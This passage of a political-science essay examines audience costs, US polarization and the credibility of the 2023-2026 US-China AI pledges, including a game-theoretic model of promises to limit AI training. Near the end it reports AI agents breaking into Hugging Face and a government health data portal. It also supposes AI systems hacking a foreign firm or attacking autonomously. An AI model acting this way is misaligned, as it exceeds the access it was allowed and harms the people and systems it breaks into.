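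This is the best evidence that audience costs can survive polarization, though it dates from before Trump took office and concerns threats. Voters in a real dispute also hear from party leaders. *Alliance Commitment in an Era of Partisan Polarization* (2023) describes four survey experiments on whether Americans would defend South Korea. Voters supported the ally when the questions did not indicate where the parties stood. Webley-Brown and Sukin (2025), in *Divisions at Home, Broken Promises Abroad?*, cite this research as a sign that polarization may keep the United States from fulfilling its alliance commitments. They also quote its suggestion that a president who can rely on loyal supporters may face less punishment at home for breaking a commitment.

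Voters also have to agree that their leader did something wrong. In a 2017 Gallup poll about Russia's interference in the 2016 election, 69 percent of Republicans said Trump had done nothing wrong, compared with 4 percent of Democrats. If a president broke a technical agreement and denied it, his supporters might never accept that there had been a breach, however much evidence the press published.

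### An opposition that always objects

Schultz's explanation of democratic credibility relied on an opposition party that chooses its objections carefully. In *The Perils of Polarization for U.S. Foreign Policy* (2017), he examined what happens when the parties seldom agree. According to a summary by the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, he expected presidents to struggle to win bipartisan support for treaties or military action. He also expected allies and adversaries to doubt American commitments because policy would swing whenever a new party took office.

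Polarization also makes the opposition's objections less informative. Suppose half of a president's commitments have enough support at home to last. If a careful opposition objects to 20 percent of these and 80 percent of the rest, a foreign government that hears an objection can be 80 percent sure that the commitment is weak. If a polarized opposition objects to 90 percent of the lasting commitments and 95 percent of the weak ones, an objection raises that probability only from 50 to 51 percent.

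*Split signals of credibility* (2025), a master's thesis, tests for this effect in disputes from 1816 to 2014. It reports that polarization makes threats by democracies less credible and has no systematic effect on threats by autocracies. But the thesis measures credibility by whether targets reciprocated, so Downes and Sechser's criticism of that measure applies to it too.

Opposition at home can help a negotiator, as it helped Schelling's union officials, but in the negotiations over Iran's nuclear program it cast doubt on whether a deal would last. In March 2015, 47 Republican senators signed Tom Cotton's open letter telling Iran's leaders that a later Republican president could easily reverse any deal with Obama. Myrick says that some in the White House had at first expected moderate Republicans to support an agreement. As the Republican presidential primary approached, the party had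 more to gain by attacking it.

The letter proved accurate. Even an opposition that objects to everything, and so reveals little about whether an agreement is sound, can show what it would do in office. Iran's leaders had good reason to believe the warning but agreed to the deal anyway.

### What it cost to leave the Iran and Paris agreements

Trump withdrew from the Iran deal on 8 May 2018, while international inspectors were reporting that Iran was keeping to its main limits. A CNN poll taken just before the announcement found that 63 percent of Americans wanted to stay in and 29 percent wanted to leave. In June 2017 he had announced that he would withdraw from the Paris climate agreement. A *Washington Post* and ABC News poll that month found that 59 percent of Americans opposed the decision and 28 percent supported it, although about two-thirds of Republicans were in favour.

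Both decisions were therefore unpopular, and Trump announced them himself in televised speeches. Yet his Gallup approval rating was close to 40 percent before and after each one. Republicans lost the House of Representatives in November 2018 but gained two seats in the Senate, after a campaign in which health care received far more attention than Iran. Most people who disliked the withdrawals probably disapproved of Trump already.

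President Joe Biden rejoined the Paris agreement in 2021. Trump promised in his next campaign to leave again, won, and signed the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. Voters had had seven years to punish him for the first withdrawal, and he evidently saw no danger in repeating it. Withdrawing did him little or no political harm at home, but American University's *How Does Polarization Impact US Foreign Policy?* (2024) lists climate policy among the shifts between presidents that have made foreigners more skeptical of American commitments.

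These cases are a weak test of whether a president can break his own word, since Obama had made both promises and Trump had campaigned against them. Staying in would have disappointed the voters who elected him. In the condition for keeping a pledge, *q* was 1 because everyone knew about the withdrawals, but *a* was close to zero among the public and negative among his supporters.

The war with Iran that began in February 2026 involved a promise Trump had made himself, though to voters and not to Iran. Myrick notes that military intervention in the Middle East was hard to reconcile with the "America First" policy Trump had campaigned on. In April, a large majority of Republicans still supported his actions, and a large majority of Democrats opposed them. This is close to the polarized country in the example, where each party's view of the president barely depends on whether he keeps his word.

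The 2018 withdrawal may have eventually hurt Republicans, if staying in the deal would have prevented the war and the war lost them votes. Myrick raises this possibility but does not claim to know whether it is true. Even if it is, a penalty that comes eight years later, and that voters do not connect with the original decision, gives a president no reason to keep an agreement.

### Constraints that leaders can adjust

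Hyde and Saunders (2020) argue in *Recapturing Regime Type in International Relations* that regime type still matters even if presidents can escape punishment and some autocrats cannot. They accept that democratic and autocratic leaders sometimes face similar constraints at home, but propose that a country's institutions set a default level of constraint on its leader, which is generally higher in democracies. Leaders can then increase or reduce their exposure to domestic audiences, within limits that also depend on the institutions.

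On a hypothetical scale of constraint from 0 to 100, a democracy's default might be 70, and its leader might be able to move it between 45 and 85. An autocracy's default might be 30, with a range from 15 to 50. A president who avoids scrutiny and an autocrat who invites it could both be at 48, and a researcher who compared the two would find no difference. But most democratic leaders would still face far more constraint than most autocrats, and both of these leaders would have had to work to reach 48.

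An American president can make an agreement harder to abandon by submitting it to the Senate as a treaty rather than making it on his own authority. A treaty requires the support of two-thirds of the senators who vote. Obama joined the Paris agreement without a Senate vote, and his administration described the Iran deal as an unsigned political commitment. Both choices avoided a vote he would almost certainly have lost and made it easier for his successor to withdraw. Myrick finds that presidents increasingly prefer agreements made on their own authority as polarization makes treaties harder to pass.

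A treaty may not bind a president either. In 1988 the Senate approved the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty with the Soviet Union by 93 votes to 5, but Trump withdrew from it in 2019, citing Russian violations, without asking the Senate. In 2020 he gave notice that the United States would leave the Open Skies Treaty, which let members conduct surveillance flights over each other's territory. He did not give Congress the 120 days' warning that a recent law required. Congress can tighten the rules, and in 2023 it passed a law forbidding any president to leave NATO unless Congress approves or two-thirds of the Senate consents.

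Hyde and Saunders also ask why autocrats don't tighten the constraints on themselves more often, which would make their promises more believable. One plausible reason is the risk to the leader. If Xi gave the Politburo the power to punish him for breaking an agreement with Washington, its members could use the same power against him over the economy or the army. An American president who asks the Senate to approve a treaty risks an embarrassing defeat, but he keeps his job. Hyde and Saunders write that autocracies can engage domestic constraints and democracies can escape them, but not "with equal ease, frequency, or risk".

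This argument explains why evidence from one president cannot show that regime type no longer matters. It is less useful to a foreign government dealing with that president now, which needs to know where he stands within the range open to him and how quickly Congress, the courts or his successor could change his policies.

### Weaker checks and foreign doubts

In her dissertation, *Partisan polarization and international politics*, Myrick argues that polarization erodes both the vertical constraints that voters place on a leader and the horizontal constraints imposed by other parts of government. Trump's second term offers examples of erosion of the second kind. In January 2025 he dismissed about 17 inspectors general, who investigate misconduct inside federal departments. A judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors. In October 2025 most major news organizations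 gave up their Pentagon passes rather than accept new restrictions on reporting. Both changes make it harder to discover a secret breach of an international promise.

Congress, with Republican majorities in both chambers, did little to stop Trump from going to war. Myrick wrote in April 2026 that Trump had entered the conflict without any real constraint from Congress or the public, at least so far.

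For *The reputational consequences of polarization for American foreign policy*, Myrick (2022) surveyed about 2,000 British adults in October 2018. Some first read that Republicans and Democrats increasingly disagreed about policy, others read that they increasingly disliked each other, and the rest read neither. Reading about the policy disagreement made people 7 percentage points more likely to disagree that the United States would be a reliable future partner. It had no measurable effect on whether they expected the United States to defend Britain or keep its existing commitments. Reading about mutual dislike had no clear effect on any of these views. Participants seem to have worried that the next American government would want different things, as Schultz had predicted.

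The effects were larger when Webley-Brown and Sukin asked people to picture an American government in 2028. In August 2024 they surveyed 6,009 people in the United States, Australia, India, Israel and the United Kingdom. Describing the American public as highly polarized reduced the share who viewed that government favourably by 17.6 points, and describing the president as very partisan reduced it by 14.6. Polarization also lowered confidence in American nuclear deterrence. A smaller survey of Americans and Britons in June 2025, after Trump returned to office, produced similar results. According to the Peace Research Center Prague's *New cross-national survey data*, the damage occurred whichever party was in control, so it could outlast a change of government.

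None of these participants lived in China, and most of the questions concerned promises to defend an ally. A Chinese official assessing a pledge of restraint might see some advantage in a divided government that struggles to act. But he would share the British participants' worry about the next president, who could abandon a pledge of restraint as easily as a partnership.

Friedman (2024) thinks that accounts of American unreliability exaggerate how much has changed. He argues that the fiercest disputes concern goals the United States has added since the 1950s, such as promoting political change abroad, and that neither party has abandoned the older commitments that both once supported. Even the Truman and Eisenhower administrations recognized that the bipartisanship of their time could not have sustained the newer goals. On this view, the Iran and Paris agreements were vulnerable because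 they never had support from both parties, so their fate is weak evidence about NATO. Friedman wrote before Trump's second term. His distinction also gives Beijing limited reassurance, since a new pledge of restraint towards a rival would not be one of the older commitments.

### The midterm elections of November 2026

On 3 November 2026 Democrats won both chambers of Congress. Mesa's *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats* (2026) reported that they had gained seven Republican-held Senate seats, for a total of at least 54, and were heading for about 255 of the 435 House seats. Voters were worried about the cost of living, the war with Iran and the country's direction, according to The Indian Express' *US midterm election results 2026* (2026).

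This was a severe punishment, and foreign policy contributed to it. But voters who objected to the war could have been reacting to its cost, length or effect on prices, and there is little sign that they were punishing the president for breaking his word. Snyder and Borghard reached the same conclusion about Carter's defeat in 1980. The result should make a president wary of long wars and rising prices, and of breaking a promise if he expects that to lead to either.

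From January 2027 the new majorities can block legislation, investigate the administration and hold up Trump's appointments (Financial Express, *US Midterms 2026*, 2026). Their committees can summon officials and demand documents, which Republican committees had little reason to do. If the administration secretly broke an international pledge, the chance of discovery, *q*, should therefore be higher than in 2026.

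The Democrats cannot force Trump to keep a pledge he made on his own authority. He could veto a law requiring him to keep it, and they are at least 11 votes short of the two-thirds needed in the Senate to override a veto. They would need the same two-thirds to remove him from office after an impeachment. They may also disagree about which pledges to defend, since the party, as Mesa describes it, includes both democratic socialists and moderates from states that Trump won.

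Presidents tend to issue more orders of their own when the other party controls Congress, which may be one reason foreigners dislike divided government. In Webley-Brown and Sukin's experiment, divided government reduced favourable views of the American government by 8.7 points, while a Democratic Congress increased them by 4.1. If the two effects are additive, replacing a Republican Congress with a Democratic one under a Republican president would lower favourable views by 4.6 points. The midterms could therefore make an American breach easier to expose without making foreigners more confident.

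The Constitution also bars Trump from running for president again, so voters cannot punish him directly for anything he does after November 2026. They can punish the Republican candidate in 2028, and Trump may care about that or about his historical reputation. When he met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November, he said there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge" (Ng 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*), though he must leave office in January 2029.

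Beijing can still create a political penalty for breaking a promise. Trump said in Shenzhen that he would ask Xi to do more for American farmers, and an analyst told Ng that a farm deal could help him at home after his party's losses in agricultural states. If China bought more American crops and then stopped when Washington broke a promise, farmers would have a reason to complain to Republican politicians.

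### Courts, reporters and leaks

The case for American institutions rests on the number of people who can expose or obstruct a president without his permission, and does not require voters to care about promises as such. After the midterms, Trump said he was "absolutely willing to accept those results", according to International Business Times' *Democrats Flip House and Senate in 2026 Midterms* (2026), though CBS News' *2026 midterm election live updates* (2026) reported that he had ordered a Justice Department investigation into impeachment threats. His opponents will nevertheless take control of Congress while he is still president, which no election in China could do to Xi.

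American courts can overrule a president on matters he cares about. In February 2026 the Supreme Court decided that a 1977 emergency law did not allow Trump to impose sweeping tariffs, and two of the justices he had appointed joined the majority. Courts are less useful for enforcing promises to other states. When President Carter ended the defence treaty with Taiwan, members of Congress sued, and in 1979 the Supreme Court dismissed the case without deciding whether he had the power to end it. Still, whatever judges think of a treaty, they help to keep *q* high when they stop an administration from punishing a newspaper or a whistleblower.

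Leaks can also embarrass presidents quickly. In June 2025 Trump claimed that American air strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear enrichment sites. Within three days CNN and the *New York Times* reported on a preliminary intelligence assessment that the strikes had set the program back by only a few months. China, by contrast, kept quiet about its losses at Galwan for months. Even in the United States, though, the warrantless eavesdropping that President George W. Bush authorized in October 2001 stayed out of the newspapers until December 2005.

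The Iran-Contra affair is a rare example of American institutions exposing and punishing a secret breach of a public position. The Reagan administration embargoed arms to Iran and pressed other countries not to sell it weapons, but from 1985 the administration secretly supplied Iran with missiles, hoping to free American hostages. A Lebanese magazine revealed the sales in November 1986. Over the following month, President Reagan's approval rating fell from 67 to 46 percent in a *New York Times* and CBS News poll. Democrats had just won back the Senate, and Congress held televised hearings the next summer.

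Reagan's popularity fell so far partly because many of his own supporters turned against him, which is less likely in a more polarized country. Americans also hated the policy, since Iran had held their diplomats hostage only a few years earlier. A president caught secretly getting ahead of China in a technology he had promised to limit might face a very different reaction. Myrick counts investment in technological competition with rival powers among the few foreign policies that both parties still support.

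## 2023 to 2026: the AI pledges exchanged by Washington and Beijing

Since November 2023 the United States and China have pledged to talk about the risks of AI, to warn each other about serious incidents and to keep people involved in some military decisions. The pledges differ in how much each government told its own public and in how easy a breach would be to recognise. Neither Biden nor Trump has publicly promised China that the United States will stop developing any kind of AI, and Xi has made no such promise to the United States.

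### Talks in Geneva and a statement in Lima

Biden and Xi first promised to discuss AI on 15 November 2023, when they met near San Francisco. The White House said they would address the risks of advanced AI "through U.S.-China government talks", and the Chinese government also announced a dialogue. Neither government announced the ban that newspapers had predicted on AI in armed drones and in the control of nuclear weapons.

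The talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. In separate accounts afterwards, the Americans said they had raised concerns about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry. Both governments had promised only to talk, so they had kept their word. They held no second round before Biden left office in January 2025, and neither leader faced any visible penalty at home for letting the talks lapse.

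On 16 November 2024, at a summit in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The official Chinese summary made the same point, so both publics could read the same promise. The United States, Britain and France had already made similar declarations, and in May an American official had urged China to do the same.

This promise was more precise than the one about talks, but a breach would be very hard to detect because governments closely guard how their nuclear command systems work. Biden also had little to lose, since Trump had won the presidential election eleven days earlier and Biden had nine weeks left in office. The promise may last anyway, because few leaders would want to let a machine decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

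In December 2024 Congress gave the American side of the promise some domestic support by declaring, in the annual defence act, that AI should not compromise the principle that people must act to carry out a president's nuclear orders. The act set no penalty, but members of Congress could cite it against any later president, whatever he thought of Biden's promise to Xi.

### Beijing, May 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, from the Tsinghua University research centre CISS, records that he and Xi agreed to launch a dialogue on AI between their governments. Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun confirmed the plan on 19 May, according to the South China Morning Post (2026).

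The two governments emphasised different things to their publics. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) of 17 May announced "historic deals" for American workers, farmers and industry. Liu (2026), of the Council on Foreign Relations, compared the official accounts and found that Washington was advertising deals and Beijing a doctrine. Both used the phrase "strategic stability", but with different meanings. Fudan CGAIG (2026), an AI governance centre at Fudan University in Shanghai, thought the meeting had helped to bring AI into a "more pragmatic framework" for talks.

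In July Reuters reported that the talks would probably take place in September, shortly before Xi's visit to Washington. They would be the first on AI under Trump (Washington Examiner, *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*, 2026). According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators said Washington wanted the talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand in AI. They pointed out that China had just formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at a conference in Shanghai. Readers who accepted this account would see the talks as an American request and would have little reason to blame Xi if they failed.

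### Two texts and two names in September

By September the Trump administration was calling AI "super intelligence", or SI. On the morning of his summit with Xi in Washington, 24 September, Trump said SI would be a big topic but that "I want to leave it exactly where it is", and that China's position was the same (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). At the welcome ceremony that day, he said the two leaders' decisions on security, technology and SI could advance peace and prosperity for decades (박, *트럼프 "시진핑과 안보·기술·슈퍼지능 논의…평화번영 증진"*, 2026). Xi called for safeguards to keep AI "under human control", as a Business Times headline put it (*‘Under human control’*, 2026).

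The summit produced written commitments. On 25 September, the White House published its *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the state visit. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that it contained two main promises on AI. The governments would hold a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next meeting by November, and set up a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), both governments announced the incident channel and agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

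Washington and Beijing did not agree on what to call the technology. The White House told Americans that both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence". China's statement of 26 September referred to a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", as Pakistan's *Express Tribune* reported, although Chinese officials said they valued Washington's use of its own term. Each government could therefore describe the same dialogue to its public in the words it preferred.

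The difference may be harmless as long as both governments mean AI in general. But many people use "superintelligence" only for future systems far more capable than any human. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, used it that way in a November essay that VOA quoted. If a later American administration returned to the narrower meaning, it could claim that it had no duty to report an accident with an ordinary AI system because the accident was not an "SI incident".

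Even with an agreed name, it would be hard to show that either side had failed to use the channel, whereas a missed meeting of the dialogue would be easy to notice. Berkowitz noted that nobody had said which incidents were serious enough to report or what a government would have to tell the other. Suppose an AI system at an American company broke into a Chinese firm's computers and Washington kept quiet. Chinese officials would first have to discover the break-in and trace it to the system. Even then, American officials could say it was too minor to report.

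Bessent described the next steps in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and "for keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange would not oblige either government to hold back a model that fails a test. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, reported him as saying that the dialogue had already begun. Bessent also warned against "illusions" about the differences between the two countries.

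### What Bessent said about Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on the role of humans in military decisions. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying that people should always have a part in "any military decisions that SI makes", and that the technology must not be "autonomous for major military actions". He then said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

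These sentences describe three different promises. The first covers every military decision in which AI takes part, the second only major actions, and the third only the launch of a major operation. Warship defences that fire automatically at an incoming missile would break the first promise but probably not the others, because shooting down one missile is hardly a major action. An officer who launched a thousand drones and let them choose their own targets would break the first promise but keep the third, because a person launched the operation. Whether the officer broke the second would depend on what "autonomous" means.

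"Involved" is vague too. It could describe a commander who spends an hour questioning a computer's recommendation, or one who approves it in three seconds and decides very little. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military hopes to use AI to decide faster than its opponents. He warned that, without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's advice.

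Outsiders would also struggle to recognise a breach. After an attack, other governments can see what it destroyed but not whether a person approved it, and the accused government could name an officer and claim that they had. Proof might require captured software, a defector or an official inquiry. Udinmwen (2026) observed on 28 November that neither government had explained how the understanding would work, in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

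Both governments can also keep building autonomous weapons without clearly contradicting the promise Bessent described. On 30 September the American secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's use of AI and drones (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*). The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, as revised in 2023, already required "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", so an American commander who followed it could plausibly claim to be keeping the promise without changing anything.

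### Three accounts of one conversation

VOA reported that no written statement released after the talks contained the understanding. The White House didn't answer The Epoch Times's request for more detail, and no White House document setting out the terms seems to have appeared since. The closest substitute is a post on X by Rapid Response 47, a White House account, quoting Bessent's remarks on CNBC. The post shows that the White House was happy for Americans to hear his version, but it didn't define any of his terms.

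Trump described the conversation more loosely. According to HuffPost Greece's *Τραμπ*, he told NBC that he and Xi thought it would be good to have at least minimal guardrails and, asked what "minimal" meant, said they had not discussed definitions. He told Fox News that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", and on 20 November he spoke at the White House of "joint guardrails". Voters who heard only these remarks could not have known that he had promised anything about military decisions.

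The Chinese account was different again. Xinhua reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and "ensure that AI remains under human control", as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). This sentence does not mention military decisions, and it states what Xi thought the countries should do, not what they had agreed. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 had already called for AI to remain under human control.

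Xi's words are compatible with Bessent's, and Xi may have agreed at the meeting to everything Bessent described. As commanders-in-chief, he and Trump could each tell their generals about the understanding without publishing it. But a Chinese official who read only Xinhua's sentence would not know that Xi had made a specific promise about military operations. That sentence gave Xi hardly any audience for the pledge, though Bessent's interview may have given Trump a small one.

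### "As long as you and I are in charge"

Trump opened the Shenzhen meeting by assuring Xi that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". Ng reported that Xi was similarly personal, saying that Trump's efforts would "go down in history" and that he would keep working with Trump to steer relations. Trump was talking about relations in general, not about AI, but his remark tied good relations to the two men staying in power, and Trump has to leave office in 26 months.

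Human control over military AI has to last much longer than that. The temptation to let machines decide will probably grow as they become faster and more reliable, so the promise may be hardest to keep under leaders who were not in Shenzhen. If a successor in Washington or Beijing sees the understanding as a personal one between Trump and Xi, he can ignore it without feeling that he has broken his country's word.

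A president who wanted to abandon the Shenzhen understanding would have no document to withdraw from and could stop mentioning it. When Trump left the Iran and Paris agreements, he had to announce it, and his opponents had a text they could accuse him of abandoning. With the Shenzhen understanding, voters could not identify the day the president broke the promise, and members of Congress could not easily prove what the promise had been.

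### How Congress and the press received the pledges

Some members of Congress had been working on human control of weapons before Shenzhen. In June Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, introduced two bills to preserve human accountability and judgement as the American military adopts AI. Neither had passed by late November. If Congress passed such a law, officers would have to follow it whatever happened to the understanding with Xi, and Kelly's committee could question them about it.

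Other lawmakers wanted to go much further. Representative Yassamin Ansari, also a Democrat, reposted Wang's essay and called for Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Her demands concerned AI companies, not what Trump had told Xi. Politicians who share her views might attack Trump for promising too little, and some might also attack him if he broke that promise. Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation", so supporters who took this seriously would probably not punish him for abandoning a rule he had agreed with China.

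The American press treated the September agreement as modest progress. CBS News reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the working groups that might keep disputes from escalating. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) weighed the countries' shared risks against their rivalry.

Rivalry also dominated the news around the Shenzhen summit. Three days before it, the Commerce Department had restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reported that Bessent's department had helped write the rule. The head of the chipmaker Nvidia had just resigned over a relationship with a suspected Chinese agent. In the CNBC interview where he described the understanding, Bessent called Chinese AI models "dangerous"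 and said the United States must stay ahead. Americans who heard this would have little reason to be upset if their government later broke a promise to China in order to stay ahead.

Chinese internet users paid attention to the summit's friendlier moments. Ng describes a video that trended on Chinese social media, in which Trump drew back a curtain in his limousine to look at the night sky. Some users took this as a sign of how safe he felt in China. A summit that made Xi look like a successful host could raise his standing even if no one remembered what he had said about AI.

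### Which pledges a leader would pay for breaking

Under the condition for keeping a pledge, *q* × *a* > *g*, Trump might risk little by breaking the Shenzhen understanding in secret. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that Americans learn that an AI system carried out an attack on its own. Because nobody has defined a "major" action, suppose also that there is only a 50 percent chance that they accept this as a breach. The overall chance of exposure, *q*, is then 10 percent. If the audience cost, *a*, is 30, Trump's expected penalty is 3. A clear written definition might raise the second chance to 90 percent, but the expected penalty would still be only 5.4, because the attack would probably remain secret.

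The gain from breaking the pledge, *g*, could be much larger. On 20 November Trump told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins", and Chinese officials can infer that he sees a great deal to gain from being ahead. Few people in China are able to punish Xi, so *a* may be close to zero for him even if a breach were discovered.

The promise to hold the SI Dialogue has the opposite problem. Everyone could see if the two governments stopped meeting, so *q* is close to 1, but few people would care. The Geneva talks lapsed under Biden without any visible penalty. The incident channel could matter more, because people would be angry if their government hid a serious accident. But they would probably be angry about the damage, whether or not their government had promised China anything.

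None of the pledges appears to put Trump's or Xi's standing at serious risk. The Lima statement comes closest for an American president, because both governments published it and Congress later endorsed the principle in law, but a secret breach would be very hard to discover. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the Group of 20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, which Xi plans to attend, according to AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). At the summit, they could make the Shenzhen understanding politically riskier to break by publishing it in the same words in both countries, with a definition of a major military action.

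## How each capital would judge the other's promise to restrain AI

Nothing that Trump and Xi agreed in 2026 would stop a company in either country from building a more powerful AI system. Suppose they also promised that nobody in the United States or China would use more than a fixed amount of computing power to train a model, which means building it from data. The most capable models have generally needed the most computing power to train. Each country could gain a lead by secretly breaking the agreement, so each would have to decide how far to trust the other.

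Patell and Guest examined a related promise, that the United States would not use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival even if it gained a decisive strategic advantage. They wanted to reduce the risk that a rival that expected to end up at America's mercy would attack first. They did not cover promises not to build such systems, but most of their reasoning applies to those too, because a government tempted to break a limit on training would be seeking the same advantage.

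### When the prize outgrows the penalty

Audience costs work only if the audience is able and willing to punish the leader. American voters may not want to punish a broken promise to an adversary, as Patell and Guest warned, and foreign governments may lose the ability to punish one. They normally respond to cheating by refusing to cooperate the next time, but a country with a decisive strategic advantage might no longer need their cooperation.

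Part of the trouble is what Patell and Guest call the power shift problem. A penalty has to deter a leader even after AI has made his country far more powerful, and a loss that looks heavy today may look small then. A penalty equal to 2 percent of a country's national income today would be only 0.2 percent if AI made its economy ten times larger. A record of good behaviour also becomes less reassuring, because a government that holds back while its rivals can hurt it may act differently once they can't.

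They expect some penalty for breaking a promise to remain. Even a dominant United States might prefer leading a prosperous world to ruling a hostile one, and it would lose that chance by breaking its word. But they think this penalty is probably not enough on its own to make a promise believable.

A government's aims can also change after it makes a promise, which is known as the type shift problem. The problem is worse with AI because officials may want more as they get closer to dominance. No government has ever held this kind of power, so a rival has no earlier cases to judge by and may assume the worst.

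A broken limit on training is easier to punish in time than a breach of the promise that Patell and Guest studied, because the government that breaks the limit does not yet have a decisive lead. While it trains the new system and learns to use it, its citizens can still turn against it and its rivals can still retaliate. But a broken training limit is harder to discover. A country would soon know if a rival used overwhelming power against it, whereas a training run can stay hidden inside a data centre.

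### A pledge that binds without revealing

Patell and Guest model the problem as a small game in an appendix on tying hands. Country A is either restrained, and would gain nothing by using a decisive advantage against Country B, or aggressive, and would gain *V*. Only A knows which it is. A makes a pledge and loses *m* if it breaks that pledge. B then either attacks at once, in which case each country loses *c*, or waits. If B waits, A acquires the advantage and decides whether to use it.

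If *m* is at least as large as *V*, even an aggressive A will keep its word. Both kinds of government made the same pledge, so B still does not know which kind it faces, but it can safely wait either way.

If *m*, the penalty for breaking the pledge, is smaller than *V*, the gain from breaking it, B learns nothing from hearing the pledge. Suppose *V* is 100 and *m* is 30. An aggressive A would make the pledge, wait until it had the advantage, break its word and still gain 70. A penalty of this size can make threats more informative by discouraging bluffs, but it does not discourage false promises of restraint.

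Patell and Guest found one exception. An aggressive government might prefer an early war to leaving its advantage unused, perhaps because it feared that its rival would catch up. If the penalty also exceeded *V* by at least the cost of war, such a government would refuse to make the pledge, and its refusal would reveal that it was aggressive. With *V* at 100 and the cost of war at 20, the penalty would have to be at least 120, even more than it takes to bind an aggressive government.

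Another appendix covers the possibility that a government's aims change. Suppose A's government is restrained now but has a probability *p* of becoming aggressive before it gains the advantage, and that B would lose 100 if A then used that advantage. B expects to lose 100 × *p* by waiting and 20 by attacking now, so it should wait only if *p* is at most 20 percent.

Patell and Guest present this as a threat to the pledge that binds both kinds of government. But if *m* is larger than *V*, that pledge already deters an aggressive government, so a change of aim should make no difference. The danger arises when the penalty is too small to deter an aggressive government, or when it binds the leader who made the promise but not his successor, and a penalty imposed by a domestic audience could easily have both weaknesses.

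### A rival who is not sure

These results assume that B is certain A will gain a decisive advantage. Patell and Guest think real rivals will be unsure whether such an advantage is technically possible, whether the United States is about to get one, and whether it would use one against them. The more a rival doubts these things, the less reassurance it needs.

In the example, B will wait as long as it sees at most a 20 percent chance of being dominated. If B is sure that A will gain the advantage, A must convince B that there is at most a 20 percent chance A would use it. But if B thinks A has only a 40 percent chance of gaining the advantage, B can tolerate a 50 percent chance that A would use it, since 40 percent of 50 percent is 20 percent. So even a promise that many people in B's government disbelieved could be enough to prevent a war.

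The promise may also need to last only a limited time. If China expected to catch up within four years, for example, it would need American restraint until then and could rely on its own strength afterwards.

A promise must be more credible to persuade a rival to limit its own AI than to prevent a war. A Chinese leader who saw a 15 percent chance of American domination might decide against attacking, but would still have good reason to keep building AI as fast as he could.

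### How strict an audience would have to be

A leader considering a secret breach of a training limit will keep the pledge if *q* × *a* > *g*, where *q* is the chance that his audience learns of the breach, *a* is the penalty it would then impose, and *g* is his gain from cheating. Suppose, using invented numbers, that cheating is worth 20 to him. If his audience has an 80 percent chance of learning of the breach, the penalty must exceed 25 to stop him. If the chance is only 20 percent, the penalty must exceed 100.

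If the worst a leader's audience can do is remove him from office, and that would be a loss of 100 to him, then no punishment available to it will stop him from cheating when it has only a 20 percent chance of finding out. If a technical advance raised the gain from cheating to 60, the penalty would have to exceed 75 when the chance of discovery is 80 percent, and 300 when it is 20 percent.

Now suppose citizens would be pleased to learn of the breach, and their approval is worth 10 to the leader. If they have an 80 percent chance of finding out, cheating is worth 28 to him: 20 from the lead over his rival and 8 from the expected approval. If they have a 20 percent chance, it is worth 22, so better information at home makes this leader more likely to cheat.

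Most real audiences would be divided. If one group would impose a penalty of 40 for cheating and another would give a reward of 25, the net penalty would be 15. With an 80 percent chance of discovery, the leader would expect to lose 12. A foreign government that saw only the angry group would expect him to lose 32. If he gains more than 12 but less than 32 by cheating, he will cheat, and that government will wrongly trust him.

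### Washington's doubts about a Chinese promise

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said little in public about whether China would keep its word on AI. In his New York speech in November, he warned that the two countries' interests would not always coincide, according to HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026). In his CNBC interview after Shenzhen, he blamed Chinese models for AI-based attacks and said America's best defence was for its own laboratories to stay at the frontier, as Frudd reported.

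Bessent's account of the attacks is incomplete. VOA mentions two incidents involving American systems: nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, and Australia said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. But his preference for staying ahead still matters for a training limit, because a government that relies on its lead for safety has a lot to lose if it stops training and its rival secretly continues.

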